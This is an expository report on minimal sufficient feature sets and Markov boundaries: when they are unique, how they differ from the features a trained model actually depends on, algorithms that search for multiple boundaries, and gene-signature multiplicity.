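# Minimal Sufficient Features and the Features a Model Relies On

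## What do "sufficient", "minimal" and "relies on" mean?

Feature selection means picking, from a large table of candidate inputs, the ones that a prediction needs. A hospital predicting how long patients will stay may record two hundred measurements on each of them, most of which probably add nothing once the hospital knows a handful of the others. The ideal selection is a *minimal sufficient feature set*, a smallest set of inputs that keeps all the information in the full table that helps predict the target. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) calls one version of it a "tempting object" for prediction from tables, because it consists of the columns a model should need.

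The columns that a model should need may not be the columns that a particular trained model relies on. The two are easy to confuse, because the model predicts well and the columns it should need are enough to predict well.

Some notation makes the slide easier to see. The input is X = (X₁, …, X_d), and each X_i is one *feature*: a table column, a pixel, a token. The target is Y. The model f is a fixed function, already trained, that turns an input x into an output f(x). For a set S of features, X_S means the part of the input that S covers. People who ask which features matter may then be asking any of these:

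- Which features does anyone need in order to predict Y? The answer depends on how X and Y go together in the data. The model f plays no part in it.
- Which features can change the output of f? The answer depends on f as a function, and on the inputs that one is willing to try. Y plays no part in it.
- Which features are enough to reproduce the outputs of f on the inputs that actually occur? The answer depends on f and on the distribution of X, and again not on Y.

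An overfitted model can rely on features that aren't needed to predict the target. Suppose Y is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is an unrelated column, and training has produced the model f(x) = x₁ + 0.1·x₃. Only X₁ is needed to predict Y, but f also depends on x₃. Better training would fix this. The harder cases are those in which the model predicts perfectly well but the features it relies on still differ from the ones needed to predict Y.

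### Sufficient for the mean, or for everything

A set of features S is *mean-sufficient* when E[Y | X] = E[Y | X_S] with probability one. The left side is the average of Y among cases that share the whole input, and the right side is the average among cases that have the same values for the features in S. When the two are equal, the features in S predict the mean of Y as well as the whole input does. Ruan, Liu and Jordan (2025) use this condition in *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning*.

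Wan and colleagues arrive at the same condition through prediction error. Write R(S) for the lowest mean squared error that anyone can reach using S alone. They call S "Bayes sufficient" when R(S) is as low as the error with all the features. The error splits into two parts,

R(S) = R(all features) + E[ (E[Y | X] − E[Y | X_S])² ],

and the second part vanishes only when the two conditional means agree. The full set of features passes trivially, as they point out, so sufficiency alone does not single out a short list.

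A *Markov blanket* has to do more. It is a set S such that, given the features in S, Y is independent of all the other features taken together. Not only the mean of Y but its spread and its tails stay the same when the remaining features come in. "Taken together" is a real condition. *Using Markov Boundary Approach for Interpretable and Generalizable Feature Selection* (2023) writes the requirement one variable at a time, and that version can go wrong. Let X₁ and X₂ be fair coin flips and let Y be 1 when exactly one of them comes up heads. Neither coin alone has any bearing on Y, so the empty set would pass the one-at-a-time test, although the two coins determine Y completely. (Common assumptions about graphical models rule such cases out.)

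Every Markov blanket is mean-sufficient, because identical distributions have identical means. The converse fails. Take

Y = X₁ + X₂·e,

where X₁ and X₂ are independent features and e is noise with mean zero, independent of both. The conditional mean is X₁ + X₂·E[e] = X₁, so the set {1} is mean-sufficient. The conditional variance is X₂²·Var(e), which moves with X₂ as long as the size of X₂ varies. So {1} is not a Markov blanket, and the distribution of Y needs both features.

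Suppose e is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and X₁ = 10. If X₂ = 1, then Y is 9 or 11. If X₂ = 5, then Y is 5 or 15. The mean of Y is 10 in both cases, but the chance that Y exceeds 12 is zero when X₂ = 1 and one half when X₂ = 5.

Wan and colleagues exclude this situation by assumption and call a variable that affects only the noise variance a degenerate case. That is reasonable if only the mean matters, but someone who forecasts flood heights might care more about X₂ than about X₁.

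If Y can only be 0 or 1, mean-sufficient sets and Markov blankets are the same, because the mean of Y is the probability that Y equals 1, and that probability determines its whole distribution.

### Minimal, least, and fewest

A sufficient set is *inclusion-minimal* when none of its proper subsets is sufficient. An inclusion-minimal Markov blanket is called a *Markov boundary*. A sufficient set is *least* when every other sufficient set contains it. There can be at most one least set, since two of them would have to contain each other and so be equal.

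A least set is always inclusion-minimal, but the converse can fail. Suppose the second column of a table is an exact copy of the first, X₂ = X₁, and Y = X₁ + noise. Then {1} and {2} are each sufficient, while the empty set is not (provided X₁ varies). So both {1} and {2} are inclusion-minimal, but neither contains the other, so there is no least set.

Whether this table has a minimal sufficient set therefore depends on the definition. Ruan and colleagues define the minimal sufficient feature set as the intersection of all mean-sufficient sets, provided that the intersection is itself mean-sufficient. This report calls such a set a least set. With a copied column the intersection is empty, and they give this case as an example where no minimal sufficient set exists. *Information Theoretic Methods for Variable Selection* instead calls a set minimal when no proper subset of it carries the full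 information about Y, so the table has two minimal sets under that definition.

The term "Markov blanket" is also used inconsistently. In *A greedy feature selection algorithm for Big Data of high dimensionality*, it means the minimal set, which is a Markov boundary in the terms above. Saying "the" Markov boundary can also mislead, since Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013) point out in *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* that some distributions have several. However, a least set does exist when the features vary freely enough.

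"Smallest" can also mean having the fewest members, and an inclusion-minimal set need not be smallest in this sense. Suppose X₁ is a code that combines a region and a district, X₂ is the region, X₃ is the district, and Y depends on both region and district. Then {1} and {2, 3} are both inclusion-minimal, but {1} has fewer members. These definitions assume that we keep or drop whole columns. If combinations of columns are allowed, the counterpart of the least set is the *central mean subspace*, which is the smallest linear subspace such that projecting X onto it preserves E[Y | X], if one exists.

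### What a model depends on

Nothing so far has involved f, and bringing it in requires a set of inputs on which to evaluate it. The *support* is the set of combinations of feature values that can occur under the data distribution. A *product domain* is a set of inputs that contains every combination of the individual feature values, including any that cannot occur under that distribution.

The *dependence set* of f on a stated domain contains feature i if two inputs in the domain differ only in feature i and get different outputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) states the opposite condition as part of an axiom called Dummy for attribution methods, which divide a model's output among its features. Under this axiom, a feature should get no credit if changing its value never changes the output, whatever values the other features have.

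Now return to the copied column and consider the models

f_w(x) = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂,

one for each number w. Every input that occurs has x₁ = x₂ = t for some t, and there f_w gives w·t + (1 − w)·t = t. All these models make the same predictions on all the data that there will ever be, and no test on inputs from the distribution can tell them apart. As functions they are quite different:

| Model | Formula | Output at (4, 4) | Output at (3, 5) | Dependence set on all pairs |
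|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | x₁ | 4 | 3 | {1} |
| w = 0 | x₂ | 4 | 5 | {2} |
| w = 1/2 | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 4 | 4 | {1, 2} |
| w = 10 | 10·x₁ − 9·x₂ | 4 | −15 | {1, 2} |

The input (3, 5) never occurs, so E[Y | X] has no determined value there, and none of the four outputs is wrong. The data don't determine w, so the w a training run ends up with depends on the training procedure.

The last row also shows that a list of features leaves out how much a model relies on each one. *Reliance* is how far a fixed model's output changes, over a stated set of inputs, when one feature changes and the others are held fixed. Raising x₁ by one unit while holding x₂ fixed changes the output of f_w by w, which can be 0, 1/2 or 10. The dependence set is {1, 2} at both w = 1/2 and w = 10, but the same change in x₁ moves the output twenty times as far at w = 10.

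A function's dependence set can change with the domain, so the domain has to be stated every time. No two inputs in the support of the copied-column data differ in only one feature, because x₁ cannot change without x₂. Every f_w therefore has an empty dependence set on that support, even though its output varies. This is why dependence is defined on a product domain, where changing one coordinate always gives another admissible input.

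The remaining option is to require that S reproduce the outputs of f on the support, meaning that any two inputs in the support that agree on S get the same output. For the copied column, {1} and {2} each do this for every f_w. Even the model f(x) = x₁, whose formula doesn't contain x₂, is reproduced by {2}. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves that, for finite inputs, the sets that reproduce a fixed system's response on the support are exactly the Markov blankets of that response. This is the old definition with f(X) in place of Y. It describes the model's behaviour on the data, and it has all the ambiguity of the copied column.

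The gap also appears outside toy formulas. Simas took a decision tree trained on small images of handwritten digits, each reduced to sixteen blocks with four possible values per block. Eleven blocks are enough to reproduce all the tree's predictions on 510 distinct held-out inputs, but fifteen are needed over all 4¹⁶ combinations of block values. For each of the four extra blocks, there is a pair of inputs that differ only in that block and get different predictions. The held-out inputs are only a sample of the handwriting that can occur, so the number needed on the true support is at least eleven and at most fifteen. Many of the 4¹⁶ combinations don't look like handwriting, and it may be reasonable not to care what the tree does with them. But then the claim is only that eleven blocks reproduce the tree's predictions on the held-out inputs, which is weaker than saying that the tree ignores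 the other five.

### Reading a feature list as an account of a model

Suppose an auditor has to find out whether a hiring model uses an applicant's sex. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, describe a toy moving company with two yes-or-no features, "is male" and "is good lifter". One of their models recommends hiring only when both are true. In their input distribution, 10 percent of applicants are women who lift poorly, 40 percent are men who lift poorly, 50 percent are men who lift well, and none are women who lift well. The model's output therefore equals "is good lifter" everywhere on the support, and that feature alone is the least sufficient set there. An auditor who reads that set as the list of features the model uses would clear the model. But the model would reject a woman who lifts well and recommend hiring a man who lifts well. On the product domain, where all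 four combinations occur, its dependence set contains both features.

A *local sufficient subset* explains a single decision. It is a set of one input's features whose values, when held fixed, keep the model's prediction the same while the other features vary in a stated way. For a man who lifts poorly, the lifting value alone is sufficient, because the model predicts "no hire" regardless of the value for sex. This is true of his case but is not evidence about the model as a whole.

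An attribution method can also give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Merrick and Taly's second model hires all men and nobody else. For a man who lifts well, the attribution method SHAP, in the version they analyse, gives sex and lifting equal credit of 0.05 each because the two are correlated in the data, even though lifting has no effect on the model. Chen and colleagues found the same problem with a linear model trained on real health records to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but Shapley values that follow the correlations in the data still gave it some of the importance.

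They see this as useful because attributions that follow the data can reveal when a model depends implicitly, through correlated features, on a sensitive feature that its builders removed. So an auditor has to decide what the rule forbids. If it forbids the model to respond to the recorded attribute, the auditor needs to establish the dependence set on a product domain. If it forbids decisions that track the attribute, finding that the attribute is not in the dependence set does very little to show compliance. For example, suppose X₂ is an exact copy of the forbidden attribute X₁ under another column name. The model f(x) = x₂ does not depend on x₁, so deleting the X₁ column would not change any applicant's score, even though every score equals the applicant's value of the forbidden attribute.

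## When is there exactly one minimal sufficient set?

A table with finitely many columns always has at least one inclusion-minimal sufficient set. We can find one by starting with all the features, which are sufficient together, and removing one feature at a time as long as the remaining set is sufficient. We stop when removing any other feature would lose information about the mean of Y. With d features, this takes at most d deletions.

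Trying one feature at a time is enough, because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Suppose S is mean-sufficient and T contains S. Then

E[Y | X_T] = E[ E[Y | X] | X_T ] = E[ E[Y | X_S] | X_T ] = E[Y | X_S] = E[Y | X].

The third step holds because X_T already includes X_S, and the second and fourth use the sufficiency of S. So if we can remove a group of features together without losing sufficiency, we can also remove any one of them alone.

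The order of deletion can change the result. If X₂ is a copy of X₁ and Y = X₁ + noise, dropping X₁ first leaves {2}, and dropping X₂ first leaves {1}.

All orders lead to the same set exactly when the sufficient sets are *closed under intersection*, meaning that the features shared by any two sufficient sets also form a sufficient set. If closure holds, the intersection of all the sufficient sets is sufficient, because there are finitely many of them. Every sufficient set contains this intersection, so it is the least sufficient set, as Simas records in a short lemma. Conversely, if there is a least sufficient set K, then any two sufficient sets S and T both contain K. Their intersection also contains K and is therefore sufficient.

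If a table has only one inclusion-minimal sufficient set M, then deleting unneeded features from any sufficient set must end at M. Every sufficient set therefore contains M, which makes M the least sufficient set. It follows that a table with no least sufficient set has at least two inclusion-minimal ones. Ruan and colleagues find no minimal set for the copied column, and Statnikov and colleagues find several Markov boundaries, but both describe the same failure of closure, using different definitions.

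### When every combination can occur

Suppose each feature has finitely many values and every combination of values has positive probability, so the support is a product domain. Let F(x) = E[Y | X = x]. Then a set S of features is mean-sufficient when any two inputs that agree on S have the same value of F.

Closure now follows from mixing two inputs. Say {1, 2} and {2, 3} are both sufficient, and take two inputs that agree on feature 2:

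x = (1, 5, 7) and x′ = (4, 5, 9).

A third input, z = (1, 5, 9), takes features 1 and 2 from x and feature 3 from x′. It agrees with x on {1, 2}, so F(z) = F(x), and it agrees with x′ on {2, 3}, so F(z) = F(x′). Hence F(x) = F(x′). The same argument applies to any two inputs that agree on feature 2, so {2} is sufficient by itself.

Simas gives the general proof, which is the same. Let S and T be sufficient and let x and x′ agree on S ∩ T. Let z take its coordinates in S from x and the rest from x′. Then z agrees with x on S. It also agrees with x′ on T, because each feature in T is either outside S, where z equals x′, or in S ∩ T, where x and x′ are equal. So F(x) = F(z) = F(x′).

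This argument does not require F to be a mean. If F(x) is the whole distribution of Y given X = x, the same steps show that the intersection of two Markov blankets is a Markov blanket.

The argument requires z to be an input that can occur. For the copied column, take (0, 0) and (1, 1), with S = {1} and T = {2}. These inputs agree on the empty intersection, but the spliced input is z = (0, 1), which no row of the table can contain.

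Simas also shows that the least sufficient set on a product domain is the dependence set of F. Every sufficient set must contain each feature on which F depends, because otherwise two inputs could agree on the set but have different values of F. Conversely, suppose the least set K contained a feature i on which F does not depend. If two inputs agree on the rest of K, changing feature i in one to match the other does not change F. The two inputs then agree on all of K, so F has the same value on both, as it did before the change. K without i would therefore be sufficient, which is impossible if K is least.

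Under one strong condition, the minimal sufficient set is exactly the set of features that a model f depends on. The condition is that every combination of feature values can occur and f equals E[Y | X] at all of them.

### Continuous features

When features are continuous, each input has probability zero, so comparing F at three chosen points proves nothing. Ruan and colleagues show that a least set still exists if X has a positive density on all of ℝᵈ, so that every region of positive volume has positive probability.

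Their proof takes a sufficient set S′ with the fewest members and supposes that some other sufficient set S does not contain it. Let A be the features that S and S′ share, B the rest of S, and C the rest of S′. Sufficiency of both sets gives two formulas for the same conditional mean,

f(x_A, x_B) = g(x_A, x_C),

with probability one. Because the density is positive everywhere, the equation then holds at all points of ℝᵈ except a set of zero volume. Now hold x_A and x_C fixed and let x_B vary. The right side doesn't involve x_B, so the left side cannot change either, and f depends on x_A alone. (Fubini's theorem, which relates a volume to its slices, takes care of the exceptional points.) So A is sufficient. But A has fewer members than S′, which contradicts the choice of S′.

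Varying x_B while x_C stays put is the splice again. The positive density guarantees that the mixed inputs belong to the distribution.

Ruan and colleagues call their assumption mild and believe a minimal set exists in many practical settings, although they don't attempt a full characterisation. Read literally, the assumption fails for most tables, because it rules out any column that cannot be negative. This does no harm, since the same proof works on a box in which all combinations occur. The serious failures occur when columns are exactly related, as when a table gives height in both centimetres and inches, or a total next to its parts. If X₃ = X₁ + X₂ and Y = X₁, where X₁ and X₂ are independent and both vary, then {1} and {2, 3} are both sufficient, since X₁ = X₃ − X₂, but neither set contains the other.

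### Why correlation is the wrong test

It would be natural to blame non-uniqueness on strong correlation. Let X₁ and X₂ be fair yes-or-no features that disagree in 1 percent of cases, and let Y = X₁:

| X₁ | X₂ | Probability | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.495 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.495 | 1 |

The covariance is 0.495 − 0.25 = 0.245 and each variance is 0.25, so the correlation is 0.98. All four combinations occur, so the splicing proof applies and {1} is the unique minimal sufficient set. Feature 2 is a very good substitute, with a mean squared error of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 compared with zero for feature 1, but it is not sufficient. The minimal sufficient set is still unique if the rate of disagreement falls from 1 percent to one in a million, and stops being unique only when the rate reaches zero.

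Two jointly Gaussian features with correlation 0.9999 still have a positive density on the whole plane, so every target again has a unique minimal sufficient set.

Now let (X₁, X₂) be a uniformly random point on the unit circle. The two coordinates have correlation zero. Suppose

E[Y | X] = X₁² = 1 − X₂².

Either coordinate gives the conditional mean exactly. At the point (0.6, 0.8), for instance, X₁² = 0.36 and 1 − X₂² = 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The empty set is not sufficient, since X₁² varies, so {1} and {2} are both minimal sufficient sets. The splicing proof fails at the same step as before, because mixing (1, 0) with (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is not on the circle.

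Even when every pair of features is independent, there can be more than one minimal sufficient set. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coins, let X₃ be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, and let Y = X₁. Any two of the three features are independent, so all pairwise correlations are zero. But X₂ and X₃ together determine X₁, so {1} and {2, 3} are both inclusion-minimal sufficient sets. The second set is possible because only four of the eight combinations of feature values can occur.

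### How many combinations can be missing?

When some combinations of feature values are missing, there may be several minimal sufficient sets or only one. On the same circle, let Y = X₁ instead. A given value of X₂ is compatible with two opposite values of X₁, so E[Y | X₂] = 0. {2} is therefore no longer sufficient, and {1} is the only minimal sufficient set. Whether a gap in the support leads to several minimal sets can thus depend on the target, although some supports with gaps give a unique set for every target.

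Work on Markov boundaries approaches this through the *intersection property*. It is a rule about conditional independence that some distributions obey and others do not. For any separate groups of features A, B and C, the rule is:

if Y is independent of A given (B, C), and independent of B given (A, C), then Y is independent of (A, B) together given C.

In words, if A adds no information about Y once B is known, and B adds none once A is known, then A and B together add none. The copied column breaks this rule because each copy is redundant given the other, but Y depends on the pair.

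Strobl and Visweswaran (2015), in *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models*, credit Judea Pearl with the theorem that a distribution with the intersection property has only one Markov boundary for each variable. The theorem holds because the features shared by any two Markov blankets also form a blanket, so two different blankets can't both be minimal. To see this, let C be the features two blankets share, A the rest of one blanket, and B the rest of the other. Since both are blankets, Y is independent of B given (A, C) and of A given (B, C). By the intersection property, Y is then independent of A and B together given C. The features outside both blankets add nothing about Y given (A, C), so they also add nothing given C, and C is a blanket.

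The textbook condition for the intersection property is that every combination of values has positive probability or density. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) surveys weaker conditions. For two features X₁ and X₂ with finitely many values, we can build a graph with one node for each value of each feature, and an edge between a value of X₁ and a value of X₂ when the two can occur together. If this graph is connected, the intersection property holds for X₁ and X₂ whatever the target is.

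To see why, suppose {1} and {2} are both sufficient, so that F(x) = g(x₁) = h(x₂) at every input that can occur. Say each feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3, and only these five of the nine pairs occur:

(1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3).

The pairs (1, 1) and (1, 2) give h(1) = g(1) = h(2). Then (2, 2) and (2, 3) give h(2) = g(2) = h(3), and (3, 3) gives h(3) = g(3). So F is constant, and the empty set is sufficient. No target can have two minimal sets here, even though almost half of the combinations are missing.

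If the graph has separate pieces, some target Y has more than one minimal sufficient set. Let Y be the label of the piece containing the input. Each feature alone determines that label, so {1} and {2} are both sufficient. This can happen even if neither feature determines the other. For example, suppose a customer's postcode and telephone dialling code each determine their region. Suppose also that each region has many postcodes and many dialling codes, and that any postcode in a region can occur with any dialling code there. If Y depends only on the region, either feature is sufficient by itself.

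For two yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no target, Boege used computer algebra to find every way the property can fail. In every case, one feature exactly copies or exactly reverses the other. Even then, some targets have only one minimal sufficient set. For example, if X₂ copies X₁ and Y is an independent coin flip, the only minimal set is the empty set.

*On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) gives the counterpart for continuous densities. The region where the density is positive consists of one or more connected pieces. Two pieces are linked if they share a value of X₁ or a value of X₂. The intersection property holds for every target exactly when these links join all the pieces, directly or through a chain. With more features, the condition has to hold for each pair of feature groups at each possible value of the features held fixed.

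Peters illustrates the failure with a feature X₁ that is uniform on the two intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. X₂ is X₁ plus noise of at most 0.3 in either direction, so X₁ and X₂ always have the same sign. Y is near 10 when X₂ is above 0.5 and near 0 when X₂ is below −0.5. Y therefore depends only on the sign, which can be read from either feature, so {X₁} and {X₂} are both minimal sets. The features have a joint density, and neither determines the other within the positive cluster or the negative one, but the two clusters share no value of X₁ or X₂.

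The unit circle is in one piece and still allows two minimal sets. Peters's theorem does not apply to it because a curve has no area, so a random point on it has no density in the plane. Suppose the circle is thickened into a ring with radii from 0.99 to 1.01, with a continuous density that is positive inside the ring. The theorem now applies, and {1} is the only minimal set for Y = X₁², but 1 − X₂² still gives Y to within about 0.02. A distribution can therefore have a unique minimal set even when another set of features predicts almost equally well.

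The intersection property concerns the whole distribution of Y. For a particular target, the mean can have a single minimal sufficient set even when the distribution has several. In the earlier example, Y = X₁ + X₂·e, the mean depends only on X₁, but the spread also depends on the size of X₂. If we add a column X₃ = −X₂, the least mean-sufficient set is still {1}. But X₂ and X₃ have the same size, so there are two Markov boundaries, {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

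A unique minimal set can also omit a feature the model depends on. In Merrick and Taly's moving company example, only one of the four combinations of sex and lifting ability is missing, so the graph is connected and every target has a unique minimal set. Yet for the model that hires only men who lift well, that set leaves out sex. The least set and the dependence set agree on a product domain, but a connected support does not guarantee that they agree.

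### Reading the boundary from a causal graph

If we know the causal relations among the variables, we can read the Markov boundary directly from a graph. The graph has an arrow from each direct cause, or *parent*, to its direct effect, or *child*, and we assume that the arrows form no loops. The *Markov condition* is that each variable is independent of its non-descendants once its parents are known. Strobl and Visweswaran state that, under this condition, the parents of Y, its children, and the children's other parents together form a Markov blanket.

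*Causality-based Feature Selection* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2019) uses lung cancer as an example. In its graph, the parents of lung cancer are smoking and genetics, its children are coughing and fatigue, and allergy is another parent of coughing. Allergy is included in the set because, although it is unrelated to lung cancer in the population, the two become related among people who cough. If a coughing patient has no allergy, something else has to explain the cough, and cancer becomes more likely.

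The Markov condition alone does not guarantee that this blanket is minimal or unique. Yu and colleagues cite a theorem of Pearl's that, under *faithfulness*, the parents, children and children's other parents form the only Markov boundary. Faithfulness means that every conditional independence in the distribution follows from the graph and the Markov condition, and none arises only because numbers happen to cancel or columns happen to coincide.

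Exact copies violate faithfulness. Suppose X₁ causes Y, and X₂ is a copy of X₁. Then Y is independent of X₁ given X₂, but the graph doesn't imply this independence because it has an arrow from X₁ to Y. Peters's two clusters also violate faithfulness, and they fit two different graphs. In one, X₁ causes X₂ and X₂ causes Y, so the boundary is {2}. In the other, X₁ causes both X₂ and Y, so the boundary is {1}. Peters knows of no method that could find the correct graph from observations of these variables.

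Faithfulness is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. In the earlier example, Y is 1 when exactly one of two coins comes up heads. Both coins cause Y, but Y is independent of each coin on its own, so the distribution is not faithful to the graph. The boundary is still unique because all four combinations of the coins occur, and it contains both coins.

Researchers disagree about whether real data meet even the weaker conditions. Strobl and Visweswaran consider positive or connected densities a reasonable assumption for most data, including biological data. They acknowledge that Statnikov and colleagues, among others, have challenged this assumption, but they judge the evidence from gene data inconclusive because small samples can produce the same results. For example, the yes-or-no features that disagree 1 percent of the time have a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, chance of having identical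 columns in a sample of 100 rows.

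## How many minimal sufficient sets can there be, and can data reveal them?

One copied column is enough to give a table two minimal sufficient sets. Suppose a table has k pairs of identical columns, the pairs are independent of each other, and Y is the sum of one column from each pair plus independent noise. If every column varies, a set of features is sufficient exactly when it includes at least one column from every pair, and minimal when it includes exactly one from each. Each pair allows two choices, so there are 2ᵏ minimal sets. Ten pairs give 1,024 sets and thirty give more than a billion, and no feature belongs to all of them.

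Tables without copied features can have even more minimal sufficient sets. Suppose an object moves in a straight line at constant speed, a table records its position at twenty different times after the start, and Y is its starting position. If the starting position and speed are independent Gaussian variables, any two recorded positions determine Y but no single one does, so each of the 190 pairs of features is a minimal set. If the position is instead a polynomial in time with ten random coefficients, any ten recorded positions determine Y but nine don't, so there are 184,756 minimal sets. This is the maximum for twenty features, because no minimal set contains another, and Sperner's theorem limits any collection of such sets to that number.

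### Which features belong to every minimal set

Listing all the minimal sets is often hopeless, but we can still ask which features belong to all of them. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos (2021), in *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions*, start from an older classification by John, Kohavi and Pfleger:

- A feature is *strongly relevant* if Y depends on it given all the other features.
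- It is *weakly relevant* if it is not strongly relevant, but Y depends on it given some subset of the others.
- It is *irrelevant* if Y is independent of it given every subset of the others.

The strongly relevant features are exactly those that belong to every Markov boundary. If some boundary leaves out feature i, the set of all other features contains that boundary, so it is also a Markov blanket. Feature i adds nothing to this blanket, so i is not strongly relevant. Conversely, if i is not strongly relevant, the other features form a blanket, and deleting unneeded features from it leads to a boundary without i. The same argument works for mean-sufficient sets if "Y depends on the feature" is replaced by "the feature improves the prediction of the mean of Y".

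For example, let Y = X₁ + X₃ + noise, where X₁ and X₃ are independent. X₂ is a copy of X₁, X₄ is X₃ plus measurement error, and X₅ is independent of the rest. The Markov boundaries are {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

| Feature | John, Kohavi and Pfleger | Borboudakis and Tsamardinos | Boundaries that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₃ | strongly relevant | indispensable | both |
| X₁ and X₂ | weakly relevant | replaceable | one each |
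| X₄ | weakly relevant | redundant | none |
| X₅ | irrelevant | irrelevant | none |

Keeping only the strongly relevant features would preserve X₃ but lose everything X₁ and X₂ contribute. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos introduced the names in the third column for this reason. The older classification puts X₁ and X₄ in the same class, although a good predictor needs X₁ or its copy and does not need X₄.

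They also state that indispensable features are the same as strongly relevant ones. That is true if every Markov boundary counts as a solution, but it can fail under their definition, which counts only the blankets with the fewest members. In the earlier table, one code combines region and district, and two other columns give them separately. The code is the only blanket with one member, so it is the only solution and therefore indispensable. It isn't strongly relevant, because the other two columns can replace it.

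Wang and Wang (2017), in *On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects*, call the strongly relevant features *essential variables* and prove that Y has a single Markov boundary exactly when these variables form a Markov blanket. The essential variables are the intersection of all the boundaries, so this is the earlier condition for a least set, applied to Markov blankets. In the table above, the essential set is {3}, which is not a Markov blanket, so Y has more than one boundary.

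With d features, this takes d tests of single features and one of the essential set, however many boundaries there are. But each of the d tests conditions on almost every feature in the table, and such tests often miss real dependence, which makes a feature look replaceable. Wang and Wang therefore prefer to find one boundary M first. They then delete one member of M at a time, find a boundary among the remaining features, and test whether M adds information about Y beyond that boundary. If M adds nothing for at least one deleted member, Y has more than one boundary.

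Wang and Wang tested their method on simulated tables with ten yes-or-no features. The method finds boundaries by starting with all the features and deleting. They compared it with KIAMB, an algorithm from Peña, Nilsson and colleagues (2006), *Towards Scalable and Data Efficient Learning of Markov Boundaries*, which starts with no features and adds one at a time. In one setting, Y usually records whether the first two features differ, and two other columns record the same thing with 5 percent errors. Neither of the first two features is informative about Y without the other, so a search that adds features one at a time has no basis for picking either. Deletion did much better in this setting, while both methods did well when the features contributed separately.

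### Searching for all the boundaries

Statnikov and colleagues went further and proposed a family of algorithms, TIE*, for finding every Markov boundary. Statnikov and Aliferis (2010), in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, describe the procedure. It uses some existing method that finds one boundary, and runs it again and again on reduced tables:

1. Find one boundary M in the full table.
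2. Remove some group of features from the table and find a boundary in what remains.
3. If the new set predicts Y as well as M does, add it to the list. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with other groups until none is left to try.

On the five-feature table, the first run might find {1, 3}. Without X₁, the method finds {2, 3}, which predicts equally well and goes on the list. Without X₃, it finds {1, 4}, which predicts worse because X₄ contains measurement error. Removing both X₁ and X₂ leaves {3}, which also predicts worse, so the list ends with two boundaries, {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

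A simpler method removes all the features of the first boundary at once and searches again. This would miss {2, 3}, because X₃ would be gone. In a simulation with 72 known boundaries, all of which shared a variable, Statnikov and Aliferis found that this method returned only one. TIE* returned all 72, whether the table had 30 variables or 1,000.

The guarantee for TIE* holds for large samples and depends on how well the method it uses finds single boundaries. Statnikov and Aliferis used HITON-PC in their experiments with gene data. Peña and colleagues had shown that HITON-PC, as first published, can return a wrong variable even with perfect independence tests on a faithful distribution. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos report that their algorithm finds similar solutions to TIE* and is often orders of magnitude faster, but no algorithm can list a billion boundaries quickly.

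Step 3 depends on what "as well as" means. Two sets of features are *information equivalent* for Y if, given either set, Y is independent of the other. Equal accuracy is a weaker condition. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos give the example Y = X₁ + X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent standard Gaussian variables. Either feature alone leaves a mean squared error of 1, but together they predict Y exactly. The sets {1} and {2} are equally accurate but not information equivalent, because each has a different half of the information about Y.

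The measure of performance can also hide a difference. In another of their examples, Y is 1 with probability 0.9 when X₁ = 1 and 0.6 when X₁ = 0, and the two values of X₁ are equally common. The most accurate guess is 1 whether or not X₁ is known, and it is right 75 percent of the time. X₁ therefore doesn't improve accuracy, even though it contains information about Y.

These problems disappear if M is a boundary and predictions of a yes-or-no target are measured by squared error, since any set that reaches the lowest possible error is then sufficient. In practice nobody knows that M is a boundary, so Borboudakis and Tsamardinos recommend testing for information equivalence directly, by checking whether a model that uses both sets improves on a model that uses either one alone. This takes much more data than comparing two scores, and with too little data the test will accept sets that are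 not equivalent. They found that the number of false equivalences was often extremely high without several precautions.

### Gene signatures

Cancer researchers met this problem in practice. A *molecular signature* is a model that predicts, for example, a diagnosis or survival from the activity of a few of the thousands of genes a laboratory measures. Different groups, and even the same group with different samples, kept finding different signatures that seemed to predict equally well. One possible explanation was that the samples were too small. Another was that the genes are redundant, so many signatures would still predict equally well however many patients took part.

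Statnikov and Aliferis tested the first explanation on data simulated from a model of real gene measurements, with sample sizes from 300 to 30,000. The number of signatures that TIE* returned fell at first as the sample grew. At sample sizes of 4,500 and above, it stayed between 160 and 644, or between 53 and 279 after they dropped every signature that contained another. So small samples produce some of the multiplicity but probably not all of it. However, these ranges are wide, and an algorithm that had found the exact set of boundaries should return the same number each time. Sets that differ very slightly could also remain indistinguishable at a sample size of 30,000.

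They then used six pairs of real data sets on human cancers, finding signatures in one data set of each pair and testing them in the other, which came from a different laboratory or measuring platform. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On average, the TIE* signatures did as well in the second data set as predicted from the first, while signatures from the eight other methods fell short by 0.02 to 0.03. In five of the six pairs, TIE* also matched the best average score among the methods compared. Because "best" is relative to those methods, the result shows that many gene lists predict well and carry over to new patients, but not that any of them is a Markov boundary.

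Some of the redundancy comes from the measuring equipment, since a chip may have several probes for the same gene. Statnikov and Aliferis also list redundant biological pathways, and data processing that makes genes look more alike than they are.

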